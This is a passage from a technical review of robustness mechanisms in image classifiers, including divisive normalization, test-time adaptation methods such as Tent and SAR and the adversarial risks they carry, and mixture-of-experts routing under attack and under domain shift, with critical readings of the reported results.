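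The standard network in this comparison lacks the whole V1 stage, so the 18% is the combined effect of that stage and the division. The division seems to contribute, because a later paper on the same family of models, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), reports that the V1 stage improves accuracy on corruptions and that the divisive layer adds further gains. Cirincione and colleagues also found that the division made the network's responses to contrast and to a stimulus's surroundings more like those of real V1 neurons, though not every response property improved.

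*Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* (Miller, Chung and Miller, 2022) is sometimes cited alongside the previous experiment, but it measures accuracy on ordinary images. Miller, Chung and Miller put divisive normalization after the ReLU in all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. They arranged the channels along a line and let the influence of one channel on another fade exponentially with distance. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy generally rose by one to two percentage points, whether the baseline had batch normalization, group normalization or no normalization. The best version applied divisive normalization before batch normalization. These results show that divisive normalization need not reduce accuracy on clean images, but they provide little evidence about robustness to noise or fog.

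### Shunting inhibition, and when division fails

In real neurons, some inhibitory inputs open channels that hold the cell's voltage near its resting level. This weakens the effect of any excitation that arrives at the same time, so the inhibition acts more like division than subtraction. Neuroscientists call this shunting inhibition.

Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, tested whether this helps a classifier. Each of their artificial neurons has a tree of branches, and each branch combines its excitatory input E and inhibitory input I. At the tips of the tree, the two rules they compared are

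shunting: u = E / (1 + E + I)

addition: u = E − I

Branches further down also receive the outputs of the branches above them, and the shunting rule divides these outputs too. Every branch then passes u through a learned S-shaped function.

The main experiments used 64 such neurons, each with 120 branches arranged in four levels, on CIFAR-10. Networks using the two rules were about equally accurate on clean images. Safaai and colleagues then corrupted the test images without retraining the networks and measured how much of each network's above-chance accuracy remained.

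Under strong pixel noise, the shunting networks kept 12.4 percentage points more of their accuracy than the additive ones. When the same number of branches was arranged in a single level, the additive networks did better. So division protected against noise only when the network applied it several times in a row.

When the researchers changed the brightness of whole images by a large factor, addition did better than division in every tree they tried, which is surprising because division should cancel a common factor. Part of the reason is the 1 in the divisor, which corresponds to the constant c above and, in a neuron, to the leak of current through the membrane. Among 130 trained shunting networks, those where the leak was a smaller share of the divisor tended to be more accurate on very dim and very bright images. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the formula.

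The leak cannot explain why addition did better, because an additive branch has no protection against a common factor. Perhaps the learned S-shaped function adapts to the narrow range of values that division produces on clean images. If it becomes steep there, even a small shift in u could push a branch out of its useful range. Safaai and colleagues mention the learned functions as one of several influences but do not separate the effects of these influences.

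Pool size also mattered. Spreading each neuron's 6,000 connections over 2 branches instead of 120 raised the shunting networks' accuracy by 13.9 points under noise and by more under random brightness. Clean accuracy fell slightly. Larger pools also helped the additive networks under noise, where averaging is useful with either rule, but not under random brightness.

In a handwritten-character task where brightness and noise varied during training, the shunting network was 3.3 points more accurate than the additive one under the same kind of corruption. It did worse on dim images without noise, which it had not seen in training. Letting it learn the leak recovered part of the lost accuracy.

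None of these results clearly carried over to a larger network. Safaai and colleagues replaced two of the last layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with their branching neurons. The shunting version was more accurate than the additive one on clean images, but noise and brightness changes reduced the accuracy of both by similar amounts. AlexNet's unchanged convolutional layers processed the corrupted images before the new layers did, so this is a weak test of what division could do at the start of a large network.

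### Taking the scale from a batch of test images

Batch normalization, which most convolutional networks contain, also divides features. For each channel it computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Ren, Liao and Urtasun, in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, treat it as a special case of divisive normalization. The pool consists of the same channel in all the images of a batch.

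In ordinary use, the network stops using the pool after training. It applies the stored mean and variance of the training data to every test image, so the scale is fixed and is not a gate. Test-time normalization replaces these stored values with the mean and variance of the current test batch.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, so normalization turns values of 3 and 1 into +1 and −1. If fog halves every value and adds 3, the same two values become 4.5 and 3.5. Normalizing them with the stored clean-image statistics gives 2.5 and 1.5, and the next layer receives two unusually strong signals. The foggy batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and normalizing with these statistics gives +1 and −1 again.

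Normalizing with the new statistics does not remove noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the signal, the total standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.41. Dividing by the new standard deviation shrinks signal and noise equally, so the features return to their usual range with the same signal-to-noise ratio.

Under test-time normalization, the scale applied to a feature depends on the other images in the batch, so the same photograph can receive different scales, and even a different label, in two different batches. A squeeze-and-excitation gate computes its value from one image alone, so it always scales that image the same way.

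### Learning scales and shifts from the network's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and also adjusted γ and β during testing. There are no labels at that point, so they used the entropy of the network's predictions as the loss:

H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. A hesitant prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and a confident one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. After each batch, Tent moves every scale and shift a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy:

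γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

where η is the step size. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network, and all the others stay fixed. A γ that grows amplifies its channel for all later images, until another update changes it.

Wang and colleagues chose to minimize entropy because confident predictions are more often right and because heavier corruption makes predictions less confident. But lowering entropy does not necessarily correct mistakes. The entropy of a single prediction is easiest to lower by giving all the probability to the class that already has the highest probability. Tent is meant to avoid this by averaging entropy over a batch of images that all share the same scales and shifts.

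The table gives the errors Wang and colleagues reported. The CIFAR figures are for the heaviest corruption level, and the ImageNet-C figures are averages over all five levels.

| Test set | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C | – | 49.9% | 44.0% |

Tent's 44.0% error on ImageNet-C was a record in 2020. The best earlier result, 47.4%, required training with adversarial noise and restyled images. On CIFAR-10-C, however, 23.5 points of Tent's 26.5-point gain came from the new statistics and only 3 from learning scales and shifts.

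*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) also found that most of Tent's gain comes from the new statistics. The study tested a WideResNet-28-10 on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and new statistics alone raised it by 12.2. EATA, which learns only from predictions that are confident and not too similar to earlier ones, gained almost exactly as much as the statistics alone, so its filter apparently left it few predictions to learn from.

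The evidence that rescaling itself improves robustness is clearer here than for most mechanisms in this literature. The weights are the same with and without the new normalization statistics, no one trained the network for this purpose, and the result doesn't depend on the strength of an adversarial attack.

Tent added 28 points on noisy images, 15 on blurred ones, 8 on digital artefacts and 5 on weather. Noisy images gained the most even though rescaling cannot remove noise, presumably because much of the damage comes from features leaving their usual range, which rescaling can correct. Each method did worse than the original network in six or seven of the 75 conditions. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, on which the original network already classified at least 90% of images correctly.

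Tent can also fail on a large shift. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Small batches, mixed shifts and collapse

These results come from favorable conditions: large batches, one corruption at a time, and classes in random order. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that adaptation can fail when any one of these conditions is missing, and traced much of the problem to batch normalization.

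With few images, the mean and variance are poor estimates. If images vary independently, the error in a channel's mean is four times as large with 4 images as with 64. With a single image, normalization always sets the channel's average to zero before adding the shift β, which removes the information that a channel is unusually active in that image. If half the images in a batch are corrupted by fog and half by noise, the shared mean and variance suit neither half. And if a batch contains only cats, subtracting the mean removes part of what all cats have in common.

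Group and layer normalization avoid these problems because they compute their statistics within each image. Niu and colleagues found that networks with these layers adapted more stably but could fail in a different way. On ImageNet-C with the heaviest Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 with group normalization began to assign every image to the same class.

Such a collapse minimizes Tent's objective, because the average entropy is zero when the network is certain that every image shows a goldfish. Sharing the scales and shifts across a batch does not prevent this, since one set of shifts can favour goldfish for all images. The gradients suddenly became very large just before the collapse and fell almost to zero afterwards, so the network could not recover.

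Niu and colleagues proposed a method called SAR with three safeguards. It ignores images whose entropy is above a threshold, which removes some images with large gradients. It looks for scales and shifts at which small changes barely affect the entropy. If the running average of the entropy falls too low, it restores the original scales and shifts.

The problem is still open in 2026. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports a test on fifteen corruptions in which Tent's accuracy was 12.35% on the first and below 3% on each of the others. SAR's accuracy rose from 28.63% on the first to 44.45% on the third, but it was below 2% on the last and averaged 12.68%. The best method in the test, OriTTA, averaged 40.81%.

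Guha Majumdar and Saha, by contrast, saw no collapse over a stream of 256 batches in which the corruption changed every 32 batches and the model was never reset. They used a ten-class problem and a network with batch normalization. Stability in one setting is therefore weak evidence of stability in another. They also found that larger batches did not always help Tent, although they did help when only the normalization statistics were updated.

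Corrections for small batches can improve accuracy substantially. *CAMA* (2026), a method for models that connect images with text, uses shrinkage, a standard statistical technique that pulls uncertain estimates towards a more stable value. On CIFAR-10-C, shrinkage raised accuracy by 0.5 points with batches of 16 and by 7.0 points with batches of 4. On CIFAR-100-C, the gains were 11.5 and 21.0 points. Without shrinkage, results with batches of 4 also varied much more between runs.

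### When someone else's image sets the scale

An ordinary adversarial example harms only the prediction for the image that the attacker changed. With test-time adaptation, a few malicious images can change the predictions for other people's untouched images in the same batch by altering the mean and variance they share. If the method also learns scales and shifts from the batch, the malicious images can alter the values that the network uses for later batches.

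Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this effect with batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images were enough to make the network assign a chosen wrong label to a specific, unmodified image in more than 92% of trials, for all six adaptation methods they tested. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack took forty malicious images and succeeded in more than 82% of trials. In an attack meant to cause errors across the batch, twenty malicious images raised test-time normalization's error on the remaining ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

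These figures are for a very capable attacker, who knows the network's current weights and can see everyone else's images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker who knows only the original network and sees only the outputs for their own images. Many methods held up well against this weaker attacker. CoTTA averages weights over time and randomly restores some of them to their original values. Its error on CIFAR-10-C never rose above 18.3% when the attacks were spread evenly over the stream, compared with 16.5% without an attack. Tent's error, however, rose from 19.7% to 73.9%, far above the 43.8% error of the same network without adaptation.

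Several defences limit how far a batch can move the scale. Wu and colleagues mixed the batch statistics with the stored ones:

μ = τ · μ_training + (1 − τ) · μ_batch

and likewise for the variance. With τ = 0.6, the network kept most of the benefit on corrupted images. Combined with an adversarially trained network, this cut the success rate of twenty malicious images on ImageNet-C to about 20%. Adversarial training alone helped against small numbers of malicious images, but 32 of them still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

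*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the mean with the median. In a batch of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 100 moves the mean from 3 to 22 but leaves the median at 3. As long as malicious values are a minority, they cannot push the median beyond the range of the benign ones. The table shows how often an attack on a single chosen image succeeded against test-time normalization, and how much the median reduced performance when there was no attack.

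| Test set (malicious share) | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (20%) | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C (20%) | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C (10%) | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The defence is incomplete. Park and colleagues still compute the variance by averaging squared deviations, because using a median there too lowered accuracy substantially. When 40% of the images were malicious, attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38% of the time. Park and colleagues also found that the confidence-based filters many adaptation methods use for stability let most malicious images through, because these images tend to produce confident predictions.

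Su and colleagues nevertheless recommend confidence thresholds, along with averaging the weights over time, augmenting the test images and randomly restoring weights. The two groups tested different attacks, and Su and colleagues themselves designed one that produces confident wrong predictions to get past a threshold. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (May 2026) described an attack that leaves predictions for most images looking normal, so watching for a general drop in accuracy may not reveal it.

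Adapting to each image separately and then discarding the changes removes this risk, because no image can influence another. Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually improve accuracy less than methods that use a whole batch.

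## Gates that choose between expert sub-networks

The modules described so far rescale features, channels or tokens. In a mixture of experts, each gate scales the output of a whole sub-network, called an expert. A small network called the router computes from the input how much each expert contributes. Engineers mainly use mixtures to give a network more parameters without a proportional increase in computation, since the router can skip most of the experts for any one input.

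Mixtures of experts have kept more accuracy than ordinary networks in several tests, both under attack and on unfamiliar kinds of image. But an attacker can also target the router, and few of the experiments separate the benefit of choosing between experts from the benefit of having more parameters.

### Soft and sparse routers

The output of a mixture with E experts is a weighted sum:

f(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

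The weights pᵢ(x) usually come from a softmax over the router's scores. A soft gate runs all the experts, while a sparse gate runs only the few with the largest weights, often one or two.

Suppose two experts score an image, with positive scores meaning "cat" and negative scores meaning "dog". Near x = 0.5, the first expert returns 2 and the second returns −1. The router gives the first expert a weight of σ(4(x − 0.5)) and the second expert the remaining weight.

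| Input x | Weight of expert 1 | Output, soft gate | Output, sparse gate (top expert only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | −1 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2 |

The soft output barely changes, but the sparse one switches from dog to cat. As with k-winners-take-all, the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. Many sparse layers multiply the chosen expert's output by its weight, which would only halve the jump here.

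A soft gate can still change abruptly if its router does. If the factor were 400 instead of 4, the first expert's weight would rise from 0.02 to 0.98 and the output from −0.95 to 1.95, which is nearly as abrupt as the change with the sparse gate.

### When a mixture is more sensitive than one network

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, derived a limit on the sensitivity of a soft mixture. For two experts with a single output each, it works out as

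p₁ · L₁ + p₂ · L₂ + p₁ · p₂ · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

Here L₁ and L₂ are the experts' own Lipschitz constants, and s₁ and s₂ are the weights the router uses to compute its two scores. The last term is the effect of the router shifting between the experts, and corresponds to z · dg/dx in the product rule. In the example it equals ¼ × 3 × 4 = 3, so a step of 0.02 changes the output by 0.06. The term is zero if the router relies entirely on one expert or if both experts give the same output.

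The experts themselves can be less sensitive than a single network, because each has a simpler job. Puigcerver and colleagues proved this for linear experts and a fixed assignment of the data. If the data form E groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group has its own expert, then

‖w‖² ≥ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²

where w holds the weights of a single linear model fitted to all the data and wᵢ those of expert i. If the experts' weights are equally large, each expert is less sensitive than the single model by a factor of √E, so four experts would halve the sensitivity.

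The result depends on the data. If two groups are mirror images with the same targets, the single model is less sensitive, but only because its best weights are zero and it has learned nothing. The proof also assumes that the routing is fixed, so it doesn't cover attacks that change the routing.

### Sparse experts on ImageNet

The same researchers then attacked real mixtures, comparing a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, with a version in which 32 experts replace every second feedforward layer and the router picks two experts for each token. After training on 300 million images and fine-tuning on ImageNet, the plain transformer had a clean error of 19.3% and the mixture 17.8%. Under 40 steps of PGD, the mixture still had the lower error over a wide range of perturbation budgets, with and without adversarial training. The ranking was the same under 100 steps of AutoPGD, AutoAttack's version of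 PGD.

Puigcerver and colleagues describe the two networks as requiring equal computation, but by their own figures the mixture needs 12.4 billion operations (GFLOPs) per image, 39% more than the plain transformer's 8.9 billion. A larger plain transformer that roughly matched the mixture needed 17.9 billion. The mixture therefore offers a better trade-off between computation and robustness, but the comparison does not show that it is more robust when computation is equal.

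The attacks often changed the routing. In one layer, PGD changed up to about a fifth of the expert choices and AutoPGD about half. Since the mixture still kept its lead, the researchers infer that experts give similar outputs near the point where the router switches between them, so |f₁ − f₂| in the formula above would be small. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, mixtures with more than two experts were also about equally robust. This redundancy makes routing errors harmless, but it suggests that choosing the right expert contributes little to the robustness.

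### Training the router and the experts in turn

In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built convolutional networks in which a router in each layer chooses between two experts, each made of half the layer's channels. After ordinary adversarial training, these mixtures were less robust than a plain network with half the channels.

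To find out why, the researchers adversarially trained only the routers and left all other weights as standard training had set them. Accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 0% to 37.64%, compared with 47.68% for an adversarially trained half-width network. About 76% of the attacks now left the routing unchanged, but more than half of those still fooled the classifier. When they then trained the experts too, overall accuracy rose, but the routers became easier to mislead, presumably because the experts they had learned to choose between had changed.

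Their method, AdvMoE, therefore attacks the current network and updates only the routers, then attacks it again on different images and updates only the experts, and repeats these two steps. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | GFLOPs per image | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full width | 0.54 | 50.13% | 44.72% |
| ResNet-18, half width | 0.14 | 48.12% | 42.24% |
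| ResNet-18 mixture, ordinary | 0.15 | 45.57% | 40.42% |
| ResNet-18 mixture, AdvMoE | 0.15 | 51.83% | 45.13% |
| WideResNet-28-10, full width | 5.25 | 51.75% | 45.13% |
| WideResNet-28-10, half width | 1.31 | 50.66% | 44.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 mixture, ordinary | 1.75 | 46.73% | 41.11% |
| WideResNet-28-10 mixture, AdvMoE | 1.75 | 55.73% | 45.89% |

The WideResNet mixture's lead over the full network shrinks from 4.0 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent gain was due to PGD being a weaker attack. Its lead over the half-width network is larger, at 1.8 points under AutoAttack, but the mixture does a third more computation. For the ResNet-18, the mixture leads the half-width network by 2.9 points with nearly equal computation.

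At each size, the two mixtures have the same architecture and capacity, but AdvMoE scores nearly five points higher under AutoAttack. Extra capacity therefore did not help until training also made the routers reliable.

### Attacks aimed at the router

Even AutoAttack can fail to expose a weak router. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, studied classifiers that recognise human actions in video clips, using a router to send each clip to one of four experts. They designed an attack that both raises the loss of the final prediction and pushes the router towards the expert it rated lowest for the clean clip.

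On an adversarially trained mixture with a budget of 8/255, PGD and AutoAttack each left roughly a fifth of the clips correctly classified, while the joint attack left about 5%. Adversarially training the router, then the weak experts, then the whole mixture in every epoch raised accuracy under the joint attack to about a third. The accuracy reported for AdvMoE under AutoAttack may also be too high, because AutoAttack has no loss term for the router.

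### "Divided We Fall"

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, built a defence from nine complete ResNet-18 classifiers. They trained one on clean images, four on FGSM examples with random budgets between 0.01 and 0.09, and four on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 and a random number of steps between 10 and 50. The idea is that experts trained differently will make different mistakes, so an attack that fools one may not fool the rest.

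A small router uses the image to assign each expert a softmax weight. In a second stage, the researchers trained the router and all nine experts together. Each batch contained a clean copy, an FGSM-perturbed copy and a PGD-perturbed copy of every image. They used no extra loss to balance the experts.

The attacker knows the whole system and computes gradients through the experts and the router together. This is sensible for a soft gate, which has no jumps that the gradient would fail to capture. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. Synergy-of-experts is an earlier defence that uses one expert per image.

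| Network | Clean | FGSM, budget 0.03 | PGD-50, budget 8/255 | PGD-100, three restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 92.35% | 40.97% | 36.95% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.26% | 58.05% |
| AdvMoE | 88.27% | 40.88% | 44.01% | 42.47% |
| Synergy-of-experts | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.31% | 62.03% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.37% | 64.20% |

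On SVHN, the new mixture reached 92.35% accuracy on clean images and 63.69% under the strongest attack. These figures would be remarkable for a group of small networks trained without extra data, if further tests confirmed them.

They probably won't, because the PGD attack looks far too weak. An undefended ResNet-18 should lose nearly all its accuracy at 8/255, as the undefended mixture did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but here it kept 37%. For the ResNet-18 trained on PGD, a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.03 reduced accuracy much more than 50 steps of PGD with a slightly larger budget. That points to gradient masking, unless the two attacks scale pixel values differently.

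Meymani and Razavi-Far also report an adaptive attack, which left 64.32% accuracy. The attack is meant to average gradients over random draws, but it takes only one draw and the mixture has no randomness at test time, so it amounts to ordinary PGD. They don't report results for AutoAttack or for an attack aimed at the router. A better attack would very likely lower that accuracy.

The comparison with a single model is also uneven. All nine experts run on every image, so the mixture needs about nine times the computation of the ResNet-18 that it beats by six points. By Chen and colleagues' counts, nine ResNet-18s need about 4.9 GFLOPs, close to the 5.25 of one WideResNet-28-10. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 would be a fair comparison, but the study does not include one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28-10 raised PGD-50 accuracy by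 only 1.6 points, so computation alone may not explain a gain of six. But the mixture's training was also longer and more varied than the single ResNet-18's.

One could test the gate by giving each expert a fixed weight of one ninth. If accuracy stayed the same, the defence would be an ordinary ensemble, and the gate would be unnecessary. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave such ablations to future work because of the compute required, since training the full system took about 240 GPU-hours.

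### Sparse experts under distribution shift

The best-known result on input changes that no attacker chose comes from *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses DomainBed, a benchmark in which a classifier is trained on several kinds of image and tested on a kind it has not seen. With the benchmark's PACS dataset, for example, a network might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches.

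GMoE is a small vision transformer with six experts in place of the feedforward layer in two late blocks. A cosine router picks two experts per token by comparing the direction, but not the size, of the token's features with a learned direction for each expert. The researchers wanted tokens grouped by what they depict, but expected an ordinary linear router to group them by style, sending all clip art to the same experts.

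| Network | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-S/16 | 86.2% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% |
| GMoE, cosine router | 88.1% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| GMoE, linear router | 87.8% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Experts in every second block, cosine router | 81.4% | 74.8% | 62.2% | 40.9% | 46.4% |

GMoE beat the plain transformer on three further datasets. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, which tests recognition of wild animals at new camera locations. Computation rose only from 4.6 to 4.8 GFLOPs, but the number of parameters rose from 21.7 million to 33.8 million.

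The last row suggests that more parameters alone are not enough. Putting experts in every second block adds even more parameters, yet accuracy fell below the plain transformer's on all five datasets. Each expert starts as a copy of a pretrained layer, so changing half the blocks may disrupt what the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy also depended on the router. Replacing the linear router with the cosine one raised the average by 0.8 points, about a third of GMoE's total gain of 2.5.

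Better training narrows the gap. With SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, the plain transformer averaged 67.4% on the five datasets and GMoE 68.5%, so GMoE's lead fell to 1.1 points.

Li and colleagues also found that, on pictures of birds, one expert handled mostly legs, another mostly wings, beaks and tails, and others the background. When they restyled a picture, the same parts usually went to the same experts. This fits their explanation that experts specialise in visual attributes that survive a change of style, but it does not show that this specialisation causes the higher accuracy.

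Specialisation can fail in two ways, as *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out. The router may spread every image over all the experts, or send nearly every image to the same few. The paper adds a loss against each:

L_sp = −E[ Σₘ πₘ(x) · log πₘ(x) ]

L_bal = Σₘ ( E[πₘ(x)] − 1/M )²

where πₘ(x) is the weight of expert m and M is the number of experts. With two experts, giving each a weight of one half on every image satisfies the second loss but not the first. Sending every image to expert 1 does the reverse. Sending half the images entirely to each expert satisfies both.

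Confident routing should also make a mixture harder to attack, because p₁ · p₂ is close to zero for most images. But a router can become confident just by enlarging its scores, which makes the switch between experts steeper for images near the boundary.

### Routing or added capacity?

Two experiments come closer to isolating the router's contribution. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 11.44 million parameters each. Clean accuracy was 87.86% with an ordinary final network, 88.24% with a soft mixture and 88.16% with a sparse one. Routing therefore added at most 0.4 points at equal capacity, which could be chance. They did not test attacked or shifted images.

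In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced a late block of a ResNet-18 with a mixture of up to 32 expert blocks and trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-100. At test time they switched the router off and sent every image through one fixed expert, which leaves a network of ordinary size. On clean images the router usually did better than any fixed expert. Under the PGD-20 attack, however, several fixed experts beat the full mixture in three of the five versions trained with one common balancing loss. The best reached about 25% accuracy, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary ResNet-18.

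That loss had failed to balance the load, and most images went to a few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. They do not say whether they recomputed the attack for each fixed expert. If they reused perturbations made for the full mixture, the fixed experts would look more robust than they are.

The evidence suggests that robustness to attack comes more from capacity and training than from routing. Swapping experts did little harm on ImageNet, and using one fixed expert sometimes helped on CIFAR-100. Under distribution shift, routing accounts for some of the robustness, since changing only the type of router changed GMoE's accuracy. How much is unclear without a comparison to a plain transformer of 33.8 million parameters, or to a GMoE that assigns tokens to its experts at random.
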